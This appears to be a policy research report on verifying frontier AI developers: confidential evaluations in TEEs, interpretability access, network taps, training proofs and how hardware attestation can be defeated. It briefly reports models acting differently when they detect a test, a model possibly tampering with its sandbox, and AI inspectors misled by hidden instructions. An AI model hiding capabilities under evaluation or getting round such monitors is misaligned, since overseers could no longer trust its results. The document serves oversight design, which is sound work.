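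AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The test ran in Google's cloud on one H100 and an Intel processor, both with TEEs. Google sent the weights into the TEE, where its own serving software ran the model. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its staff then graded. The report's diagram shows only aggregate scores going to the evaluator, but for this to work the full answers must have gone to AVERI. Sharing them probably did Google little harm, since the model's customers see its answers anyway, and it spared AVERI from relying on an automatic grader.

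Trask and colleagues explain that a TEE keeps its secrets unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In these pilots the cloud company was also the developer, so the evaluators had to trust the very company they were testing. They also had to trust it in more ways than the design intended:

- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.
- The operating system's source code is public, but outsiders cannot rebuild it and get the same hash, because each build uses Google's private signing keys.
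- Google's serving software contains proprietary operations, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code or hold it to the list of permitted operations. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

Google also controls the building that houses the hardware. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that makers of TEEs for confidential computing have given up resistance to physical attacks to keep overhead low. ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, advises that confidential computing is not enough to secure a whole system, and that providers should let users attest all the software they have to trust.

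The pilots therefore protected the evaluators well against accidental leaks. Prompts that stay encrypted outside the TEE are unlikely to end up in ordinary logs and then in training data, which may well be the most common way for tests to leak. The protection against a deliberate effort by Google was much weaker. The report's claim of "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong, because Google wrote the uninspected code and verified the attestation. A government that wanted to try classified questions on a foreign developer's model would need stronger protection.

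A neutral host would help. The 2024 trial ran in Microsoft's cloud, which neither Anthropic nor the British institute owned. To do the same, Google would have to put Gemini's weights in a competitor's data centre. Google could more easily let someone else verify the attestation and let an auditor read the serving code in confidence.

The report also gives no scores, so readers learn that the method worked but not how safe the model is. Even a good score would prove little, since MLCommons warns that performing well on its benchmark does not make a model safe. The report describes no attempt to break the protections, and its figure for the slowdown comes from NVIDIA. Testing Google's largest models this way would require many connected GPUs, which Trask and colleagues name as the next step. The report does not describe any way for customers to check that the model they are using has the same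 weights AVERI tested. A published hash, as in *Attestable Audits*, could make that check possible.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that TEEs could make it safer to test models with advanced hacking skills. They suggest that if such a model tampered with its weights or its sandbox (the closed environment around it), the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. Ordinary attestation covers only what the machine loaded, so this would require a separate mechanism that kept checking the model and its sandbox during the test.

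### Looking inside the model

A model's answers can mislead even an honest evaluator. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, reports that models sometimes behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which could hide dangerous abilities. Evaluators therefore want to study the model's internals as well. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued for such access and examined its security risks. Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Tlaie then worked on AI policy, later designed a system that would allow some of this access without releasing the weights.

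The design lets an evaluator work with a model's internals inside a TEE in four ways, which McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list:

- Activation capture records the model's intermediate numbers. An evaluator could train a simple detector on these, for instance to spot when the model suspects a test.
- Representation steering changes those numbers while the model runs. The evaluator could try to suppress the suspicion and see whether the answers become more dangerous.
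- Expert-routing analysis shows which sub-networks handle each token in a mixture-of-experts model.
- Input gradients measure how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes such an architecture. Evaluators take measurements through a standard interface that never reveals the weights, and everything they take away passes through a controlled exit, which limits how much they could extract. The architecture has three versions, which place trust in different parties, in the hope that a developer who rejects one will accept another. The TEE hardware is ready for production use, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

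Simple algebra shows why the exit needs controls. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers $x$ by a grid of weights $W$ to get another list, $y = Wx$. Suppose the lists have $d$ numbers each and an evaluator exports $x$ and $y$ for $d$ different tokens. If none of the inputs is a combination of the others, the evaluator can put the inputs side by side in a grid $X$ and the outputs in a grid $Y$, and calculate

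$$W = YX^{-1}$$

which is the secret grid itself, apart from rounding errors. With $d = 6{,}000$, this would take only about 4,500 words of English text.

Limiting how much data leaves the TEE works well for ordinary answers but badly for activations. Ten thousand answers of 500 words take up about 30 megabytes, while a trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, so nobody could smuggle out a large model through its answers in a single test. But if the model has 80 layers and an evaluator exports 6,000 two-byte numbers from each, that is about a megabyte per token, and the activations for a million tokens would take up about as much space as the weights. A safer rule would be to analyse the activations inside the TEE and release only the conclusion, such as how often the detector was right. The developer might still object to some conclusions, since McCann-Sayles and Verma note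 that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive.

Pour Demain has tested part of this design by running vllm-lens, the British institute's open-source tool for studying a model's internals, on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. The test used eight H200 GPUs in TEEs and ran about a third slower than the same work without TEEs. It suggests that this kind of access is possible on a very large model, although McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform and has an interest in the result. The test could not show whether developers would trust the controlled exit, because the weights of GLM-5.1 are already public.

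*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure audit systems that are possible and those in use. European regulators have shown some interest. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) lists a proposal for a European pilot in the programme of a Brussels event on 16 November, with staff from the EU's AI Office on the panel. Tlaie has led OpenMined's audit work since September, which brings the groups behind the Gemini pilots and the Pour Demain design closer together.

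### What the results can give away

The evaluator's questions can leak through the results too, if the developer receives them. Hidden code in the model's serving software could make the model fail on purpose in a pattern that spells out part of a question. If the developer sees a pass or a fail for each of 1,000 questions, it receives up to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough for one short question. If it sees only the total, there are 1,001 possible scores, and the most it can learn is

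$$\log_2 1001 \approx 10 \text{ bits}$$

which is about one letter of ordinary text. Reporting only totals therefore protects the questions well, as long as the developer cannot repeat the test many times.

Repeated testing lets a developer inflate its score even without a leak. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading laboratory tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best result. A double-blind test would not prevent this, because the developer can pick the version that happened to score best without seeing the questions. If the TEE recorded every completed run in a public log, the developer could not hide the other 26 results.

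A total alone, though, doesn't help a developer much in fixing its model. If Gemini explained how to make a nerve agent, Google would need to know roughly what AVERI had asked. AVERI could describe the weakness in general terms, or share a few of the questions and stop using them in future tests. Either way, it would have to keep writing new questions.

### Tests that need a conversation

The pilots used prompts written in advance, but a skilled tester reads each answer before deciding what to try next. Under the PySyft procedure, both sides must approve any new code before it runs. If each approval took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 trial, approving 20 revisions would take more than nine hours.

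For ordinary conversations, the two sides could approve a chat program once, and the tester could then send any number of prompts over an encrypted connection without the developer reading them. This would be harder for work on a model's internals, because testing a new idea often requires new code, which could give the tester a new way to extract the weights. Pour Demain's fixed list of four kinds of access is a reasonable compromise, but a tester who wanted another kind would have to negotiate for it.

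Another option, proposed in *Auditor in a Box*, is to run an open-source language model inside the TEE as the auditor. It could read secret material, follow up on what it found and release only a report in a form both sides had agreed on. They would still have to settle what the auditor should look for and what happens when it makes a mistake. The developer could also download the same open model and practise against it until its own model passed, so the evaluator would need to keep the auditor's instructions secret.

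## Verifying a data centre whose owner is not trusted

Signed answers, filter receipts and double-blind tests all give evidence about particular servers. A developer that owns its data centre could run those servers exactly as promised and use others to train a second model or run one without filters. Customers would hold no receipts for that work because they did not request it. Legal reporting rules do not solve this problem. The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties on models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has set up an independent technical check on the figures developers report.

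Attestation is weaker here because the developer can tamper with its own chips in private. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary concludes that attestations from inside an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own against a well-resourced state, and that outside measurements would be harder to manipulate.

Most designs for this problem come from research on treaties, in which states such as the United States and China would have to check each other. These designs assume a much more dangerous opponent than a regulator would face in a single company.

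### Recording traffic without revealing it

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from MIRI, describes such a system from end to end. Nobody has built the whole system. The prover owns the machines, and the verifier checks its claims. In the worst case Cankaya considers, each is a government working with all of its country's companies, the prover wants to do forbidden work, and the verifier wants to steal the prover's secrets.

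Both also want to avoid being caught, which makes the problem easier. If $q$ is the chance of detection, $C$ the cost of getting caught and $G$ the gain from cheating, then cheating does not pay when

$$qC > G$$

The system can therefore miss some hidden work, as long as it would probably catch any that was large enough to matter.

Guards and sensors surround a group of machines, perhaps a pod of a few hundred AI chips, so that data can enter and leave only through known cables. Cankaya puts a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, on each of these outer cables, which carry requests, answers and files. Recording traffic on the links among the chips would cost more because those links are much faster, and they mostly carry intermediate numbers that mean little by themselves.

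Suppose one of the developer's engineers asks an internal model to improve some training code.

1. The request enters the pod, and the answer leaves by the same cable. A splitter sends a copy of the light in the cable to the tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets. It treats the request, the answer and everything else on the cable as one stream of bytes.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that also splits, so the developer and the verifier receive the same ones.
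4. The developer recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The developer keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest matching the hashes to requests, answers and files.

A tap built by the verifier could still leak secrets through the timing or brightness of its signals. The developer therefore passes the hashes through its own gateway. The gateway converts the light to electricity and back, and sends the hashes on in batches or at random times. The verifier's device receives a copy of the gateway's output and can confirm that the hashes are unchanged. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Each side records when the hashes arrive.

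### Recomputing a sample

The hashes are commitments, so the verifier can ask about any of them later. It picks some at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to an isolated group of computers inside the developer's building.

1. The developer supplies the traffic behind the chosen hashes, along with the details needed to repeat the computation, such as the chip type, the software versions and the batch size.
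2. At least three small clusters receive identical copies. The developer trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. They use different hardware and software, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all.
3. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, reassembles the engineer's request and runs the model again.
4. Each then applies the agreed rules, such as whether the model was on an approved list and whether the work was training or inference.
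5. If all the clusters agree, their verdict goes to both sides through another gateway.

The weights, code and conversations never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The verifier receives the hashes, the verdict and any labels the developer chooses to publish, such as a note that certain hashes belong to a file download. When the work complies with the rules, the verdict may contain only the hashes the verifier asked about.

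The rounding differences that complicate checks on customers' answers also complicate recomputation. Cankaya argues that a developer can log enough about the order of the chips' sums for another machine to reproduce the output exactly, and has demonstrated this with an emulator on Qwen3 4B, a small open model. An exact match matters because any tolerance would leave room to hide messages in the traffic. The emulator is not yet built for speed. Fast AI chips could do the work instead, but they are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya proposes that a simple trusted device give such a chip the inputs but not the claimed output, so that a compromised chip cannot copy the expected answer.

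The fourth step is less certain when the rule concerns the purpose of the work. A computer can compare a model's hash with a list, but deciding whether the engineer's request served a forbidden purpose takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors, which an attacker might mislead with instructions hidden in the text. Keeping the traffic helps, because the verifier can check old records again when better inspection software exists, and a cheater would have to fool that software too.

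The design also assumes that the developer can account for nearly everything that leaves the pod. Much of the traffic on the outer cables is unrelated to inference, such as engineers' remote logins, file transfers and messages that coordinate the machines, and any of these could carry the results of hidden work. Cankaya lists as an open question whether explaining all of it is feasible. Training is even harder to cover because it may spread over an entire cluster. Either the guarded area would have to grow to cover the whole cluster, or the taps would have to handle the much faster internal links.

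### Which parts both sides must trust

Cankaya advises researchers to stop trying to build a complex chip that two rival states would both trust. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding circuits or altering the layout, and the change would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

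In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own chips. The only parts both sides trust are the fibre splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures around the machines, none of which does any computing. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Inspectors could also remove parts without warning and take them apart in a laboratory.

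Both sides must also trust the building's physical security, because the taps are useless if data can get around them. A hidden program could send data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it far more realistic to use jammers and electrical filters to hold such channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leave the building, but the same channel could carry about 20 words of text a second, or 1.8 million a day. The limit would stop someone from copying a large model or secretly serving many customers, but a small team might still be able to use a hidden model.

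The isolated clusters need much stricter protection because some of them belong to the verifier and process the developer's secrets. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits from them could matter. Guarding them closely is feasible because they may fill only three racks.

### When a check fails

If the developer cannot produce the traffic behind a hash, or produces traffic that does not match, it fails the check. A recomputation that gives a different output is harder to interpret, because the developer may have lied about the workload or its settings, or the equipment may have made an error. If the clusters disagree, they release no verdict and an investigation begins. The verifier's cluster could cause a disagreement to signal one bit of secret information, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

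A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and produce the same mismatch as a small false report by the owner. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even very rare errors would cause regular false alarms. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every alarm as cheating, but accepting every excuse would fail to deter cheating.

Cankaya proposes measuring the common causes of false alarms before the system goes into use. The two sides would also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive disclosures that ends with a finding of error or malice. The draft does not specify those disclosures. This is a serious gap because an investigation may require the secrets the system was built to protect. A domestic regulator's task would be easier because it could question the engineers under threat of penalties and would not have to decide whether to abandon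 a treaty.

### Prototypes of the parts

Two companies are testing parts of such a system. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, the replay method that compares output tokens. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* came after leading figures at the major AI developers asked the American government, on 28 July 2026, to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Lucid Computing operates racks of H100 servers as a test site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

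Amodo's announcement describes work in progress and gives no measurements, so it is not evidence that the taps can keep up with real traffic or that honest work reliably passes. Lucid's arrangement should produce more convincing evidence, because the attackers decide what to test. Other parts are less advanced. Researchers at Rice University have built a filter that removes hidden messages from the timing and headers of network packets, but it runs on a programmable switch. Cankaya would want a version with its logic fixed in hardware, which nobody has made.

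### A guarantee processor beside each chip

In *Part II* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose placing an extra chip, the guarantee processor, close to each AI chip to monitor its work and check it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect both chips from tampering. The guarantee processor could then sign a certificate that the work complied, without revealing anything else about it.

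In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. A modified network card could do this, since network cards already handle traffic between servers and can read the accelerator's memory. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, enough to spot-check the chip by repeating the work of one of its 192 processing units.

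Unlike a network tap, a guarantee processor can prevent forbidden work as well as record it. If a developer promised to keep next year's training below some limit, the processor could stop the accelerator when training reached that limit. Enforcing such a promise requires a stronger enclosure than verifying past work, for which the enclosure only has to show signs of tampering afterwards. The stronger enclosure must disable the accelerator as soon as someone breaks in, because otherwise the owner could remove the guarantee processor and keep training past the limit.

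The main drawback is that everyone involved has to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and scanning randomly chosen chips, or using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. Publishing the design and scanning chips would not rule out the nearly invisible sabotage that worries Cankaya. Using three manufacturers is more promising because an attacker would have to compromise at least two of them.

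Deployment would also be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the feature into all leading chip designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding the processor to existing machines would be faster, but an attacker could disconnect it more easily. Special software in existing TEEs would be faster still and could help verify past work, but it could not stop the owner from running something else.

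Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had fabricated the design or tested it against physical attacks, so that date now looks unachievable. Network taps seem better for checking a company's past work because they require no new AI chips and a regulator has other ways to stop a company.

### Power meters and other sensors

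Analog sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as power use, heat and radio noise. Their readings reveal little about what a model is doing, which the *AViD Workshop 2026* summary treats as an advantage where the parties fear leaks. Petrie and Aarne add that power use is hard to fake without physically altering the machine, and mention an early flexHEG prototype that measures it at high resolution.

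Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using power and network readings and data on how busy the chips were. The operators in those tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use alone, and a climate simulation can use power in much the same way as training. Hausenloy and Li have demonstrated an AI inspector that reads power, temperature and similar data. According to Cankaya, it classified both the type of work and the size of the model.

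A rough calculation suggests that a power meter on the whole building may not reveal a large training run. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision normally used for training, and it draws up to 700 watts. At 40% of that speed, about 3,200 H100s could reach the European threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in 90 days while drawing a little over two megawatts. That is 1.6% of the power drawn by a fleet of 200,000 such chips, and ordinary changes in demand could easily hide it.

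Meters on individual pods would be more useful. If the manifest showed light customer traffic while a pod drew full power for three weeks, the verifier would know which pod to ask about next. The verifier would still need the traffic records to find out what the pod had been doing.

### Proving how much computing a training run used

One way for a developer to show how it trained a model is to save the weights regularly and record which data it used between one copy and the next. A verifier then repeats the training from one saved copy and checks whether the result matches the next. Ansari describes a version in which the chips' own firmware hashes the saved weights, and inspectors later compare the developer's account with logs from randomly chosen chips. The replay would run on a cluster that both sides trust. These methods are plausible, but researchers have not proved them secure against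 a determined cheat.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a method in which the verifier never handles the model or the data. The method combines zero-knowledge proofs with network taps.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the training procedure, the data and the starting weights.
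2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the procedure.
3. During training, the developer commits to intermediate results at every step. Taps hash the messages passing between servers.
4. The auditor picks random steps. The developer repeats each one from stored weights and proves that the results match both its own commitments and the taps' hashes.

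The taps are essential, because otherwise all the evidence would come from the developer, which could invent a consistent record of training that never took place.

The proof also carries a running total of computing. If step $t$ uses $f_t$ operations, the total after that step is

$$F_t = F_{t-1} + f_t$$

and each proof must show that $F_t$ is still below the limit the developer declared at the start. A regulator could then confirm that a run stayed under $10^{25}$ operations without learning the model's design. Unlike FlashProve's, the proofs also follow the floating-point arithmetic that the chips actually perform.

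Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $100 million, and estimate that the extra work during training would add 2% to 10%. Most of the added cost comes from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, and the estimate for this part is based on a model with only 7 billion parameters. Storage is a smaller problem. One copy of the 405B model's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes.

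They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, but list 13 unsolved problems. By their account, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that tells a model how to adjust its weights, for a model with even a million parameters. They call this the riskiest step and say that failure would force them to rethink the protocol. Their design leaves out mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres, so it would cover at most the first stage of training for many current models. The 36-month estimate seems optimistic even for that stage.

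Even if the verification worked, a developer could train a large model in secret and use its answers to train a smaller, declared one. The proof for the smaller model would be valid, and the regulator would never learn about the larger one.

### Finding undeclared machines and work

No check of declared work can rule out this kind of cheating. To rule it out, a verifier has to know where the developer's chips are and what each of them has been doing.

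A chip registry would give every advanced AI chip an identity and track it from factory to disposal. Ansari notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, so tracking would have to begin at only a few places. Inspectors could then compare the chips in a building with the registry. A registry works best for new chips, since it would have to reconstruct the history of those already sold.

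A chip could also help prove its location by answering signed messages from servers at known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Inspectors cannot limit themselves to large buildings. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. In one such project, INTELLECT-1, the machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that it will and would apply the rules to small data centres too. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared site by its heat, though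 a few racks in an office building would be hard to spot.

Detecting hidden work on a declared machine requires other checks. The verifier can compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done. If a pod can produce 100 million tokens an hour and the records show 60 million, the developer should be able to explain the difference. The explanation will often be innocent, because demand falls at night and engineers need spare capacity, so the comparison is a poor test for small amounts of cheating.

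A memory challenge is a more direct way to look for hidden work. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that kept a secret model in memory would not have room for all the random data and would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Cankaya gives 70 to 200 nanoseconds for a read from a machine's own memory, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds for a request to another server over a fast network. A precise enough timer could detect the delay.

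As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a timer on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and filling its drives would take hours, so the developer would lose computing time. The test also covers only the moment it is run, so a developer could load a hidden model an hour later, though the taps might detect that. Cankaya treats memory challenges as an optional addition to the taps.

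### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some appear more than once because their simple versions are much further along than their secure ones.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, site inspections, reporting rules for large training runs |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers, attestation with commercial TEEs |
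| Needs research and development | Counters on the chip that record its total computing, proof of training, flexHEG, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments have signed |

Apart from inspections, the mechanisms that would be most useful for a treaty are mostly the least ready. Ansari estimates that the critical ones will take six to eight years or more, including four years for new chips to spread. During that time, other countries may learn to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to require verification features in every one. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, judging that states could not verify rules for data centres today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their schedule relies on simple verification hardware and a shared data centre that both sides have inspected, and depends less on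 replacing every AI chip.

These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and some are already out of date. Ansari placed proof of workloads by TEEs in the research category, partly because the TEEs on GPUs did not support work spread over several chips. Pour Demain has since run a model across eight chips. The ratings for proof of training and flexHEG seem more reliable, since neither has a working system at the scale of a leading developer.

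### What a domestic regulator would need

Unlike a treaty partner, a regulator supervising one company can inspect the buildings, demand purchase records, protect whistleblowers and punish false statements. Ansari expects commercial companies to attack mainly through software, for example by altering firmware or disguising workloads, and thinks current techniques can in principle deal with this. Petrie and Aarne likewise think software in TEEs may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it.

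The chip inventory would be a sensible place to start. The regulator could compare the developer's list with suppliers' invoices, cloud bills and electricity use, then count the chips in randomly chosen rooms. None of this needs new technology, and it would make it much harder to hide a cluster of several thousand chips. For training, the regulator could require sealed logs and saved copies of the weights, and have an auditor rerun a few segments of the training on the developer's premises. That would be enough until zero-knowledge proofs are ready.

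Network taps would suit models used internally, where no customer can keep a receipt. Regulators in other industries already rely on similar equipment. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network, where European financial rules require such records. About 100 American telecommunications providers use a commercial device for legally authorised interception. An AI regulator could store the hashes from taps around the clusters that run internal agents and ask an auditor to examine a sample of the traffic. One recomputation cluster under joint control would probably be enough, instead of Cankaya's three.

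A regulator would not need much of the rest, such as radio jammers, laboratory tests on glass splitters or enclosures that destroy a chip when someone opens them. It also would not need an off-switch that several governments control, because it can order a company to stop and go to court if the company refuses.

This assumes that the government wants to catch its own company. If it would rather see that company win, other countries have good reason to distrust its regulator, and the elaborate treaty designs become relevant again. A country that only uses a foreign model is in a similar position, because its inspectors have no right to enter the data centre. An American developer could refuse a British request to install network taps, just as Anthropic could refuse to give British MPs METR's unredacted report.

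## Where the hardware's guarantees fail

Anyone who accepts an attestation trusts the companies that designed and made the chip, the people who guard its keys and the building that houses it, and whoever checks the result. Engineers call this a chain of trust because one bad link can make a false report look genuine. For example, a failure in the chain could let someone falsely report to a regulator that a developer's server runs an approved model behind an approved filter. It could also expose secrets such as the model's weights or a customer's conversations.

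### The chain of trust

A chip designer could add a hidden circuit that signs any measurement on request, so that a server with no filter appears to have one. The circuit could also leak the key that protects the weights. Such a circuit could also enter a chip without the designer's knowledge, because chip companies license ready-made blocks from other firms. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* quotes an expert who complains that buyers can learn little about how secure those blocks are.

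A factory worker can make similar changes later, or someone can swap the silicon inside a finished package. The American standards institute NIST, in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), places the risk of hidden circuits mainly in design and manufacture. Leaks through side channels are more of a risk once the chip is in use. Building the factory at home would not remove the danger, since spies can recruit workers there too. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed the available defences in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* and found that none gives enough protection on its own. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that nobody can patch such flaws after the chips are installed. Counterfeit chips are less of a problem for attestation, because a counterfeit should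 have no key certified by the real manufacturer.

The manufacturer's keys are the most valuable target. A thief who had the key that certifies chips could forge a perfect report for a server that does not exist. The manufacturer could do the same, by choice or on its government's orders, and a foreign regulator has no technical way to rule that out. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary lists trust in the chip's designer, its manufacturer and their handling of keys as a requirement of confidential computing.

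Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, runs before most of what attestation measures. Malicious firmware could therefore report approved values for software that never loaded. Chips are supposed to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, but this check can fail. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google discovered in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash function to check one type of firmware, which let an attacker load a malicious version.

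The approved software may also contain bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in how a program reads incoming data could let an attacker run code inside the TEE, where the weights and conversations are unencrypted. The attestation would still be valid, because the approved program did load. A key broker that releases keys to a machine in debug mode also exposes the weights and conversations, because the operator can then watch the program run.

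AI is making these bugs easier to find. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release in early 2026. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. A leading developer may therefore have better tools for breaking the inspected software than the inspector has for checking it.

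Weights can also change after the hardware has measured them. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping a single bit in a GPU's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. A check at loading time would miss this, though a check on the model's answers could catch it.

Finally, the hardware's guarantees hold only if the verifier checks the attestation report correctly. If a key broker checks signatures wrongly, an attacker can replace the approved image with a malicious one and still receive the keys. A verifier might also check the signature properly but fail to compare the measurements with the expected values. A customer whose software shows only a green tick would not notice either mistake.

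### When the party being checked owns the building

Physical custody matters most for closed models, because the party under inspection often has it. Chip makers developed today's TEEs largely for cloud computing. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer whose data it processes. A cloud company has little to gain from stealing its customers' data. But a developer with its own data centre is making the claim that the regulator wants to check, and it can open the servers at any time.

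In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that this access is enough to break commercial TEEs. They published an attack on the latest Intel and AMD products that required physical access to the machine but was cheap and fairly simple. It exposed secrets inside the TEE, including the private keys that sign attestations. SecurityWeek reports that it also broke attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on a TEE in the CPU.

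The victims therefore lost both secrecy and proof of what was running. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, the team forged a report that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical, whereas a real attacker would have filled in the approved values.

*TEE.fail* (2025) reports Intel's position that physical attacks of this kind remain outside the scope of its products' protection. AMD took the same position and, according to The Hacker News (2025), said it had no plans for a fix. The researchers suggested software countermeasures, which would probably be expensive. At the time, there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

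The vendors' answer is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who can rely on the cloud company's guards, but it does not help a regulator when the guards work for the developer. O'Gara and colleagues explain that earlier work on chip security mostly aimed to protect users' secrets, whereas verification has to treat the user as a possible attacker.

A developer that extracted the signing key from its chips could sign receipts for a filter that never ran. In a double-blind test on its own machines, it could use similar access to read the evaluator's questions. A bank with a locked copy of a model could try to extract the weights. The attack is harder in a rented data centre, because someone who works there would have to help. Network taps and recomputation on a machine that the auditor guards would still work, since they do not depend on a secret inside the developer's chips.

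### Matching the design to the adversary

Ansari argues that policy papers too often treat "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property, regardless of who might attack the device. For a closed model, four cases matter most.

| Adversary | What it would probably do | What would be adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Careless company | Serve the wrong version, leave a filter off or lose records by mistake | Ordinary attestation and a public log of measurements |
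| Dishonest insider | Misuse a valid login to copy weights, change a policy or add code to a build | Commercial TEEs in guarded rooms, with keys and approvals split among several people |
| Company evading rules | Alter firmware, disguise its work or extract keys from its own servers | Attestation, tamper-evident enclosures, surprise inspections and recomputed samples |
| Hostile state | Plant flaws in the chip supply or take chips apart in specialised laboratories | Measurements from outside the chips, using equipment that each side supplies for itself |

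Commercial TEEs protect much better against individual employees than against the company that employs them. A developer trying to catch a disloyal engineer will guard its server rooms, log who enters and revoke stolen keys, but if management itself is responsible, it controls all of these defences.

Ansari cites a RAND report that found the security features of current AI chips do not protect the GPU itself against physical attack. He expects companies to attack mainly through software, but the 2025 research makes this look less certain, because a large company could easily afford the equipment for a physical attack. Fear of discovery probably deters companies more than cost does, since engineers would have to open the servers, managers would have to approve it, and any of them might later talk to a regulator.

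Ansari considers physical attacks by hostile states on individual chips a limited threat, since editing or probing thousands of them would be implausibly expensive. He worries more about a flaw planted in an entire production run. His argument about the number of chips works well for an off-switch, which an attacker would have to remove from every chip, but less well for attestation, where an attacker might use a single extracted key to sign reports for thousands of servers.

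A verifier can close this gap by registering each chip's key when the chip is installed and asking every server for its own report. It can also check whether one key has signed more answers than one chip could produce. Cheating would then require tampering with many machines.

### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident hardware

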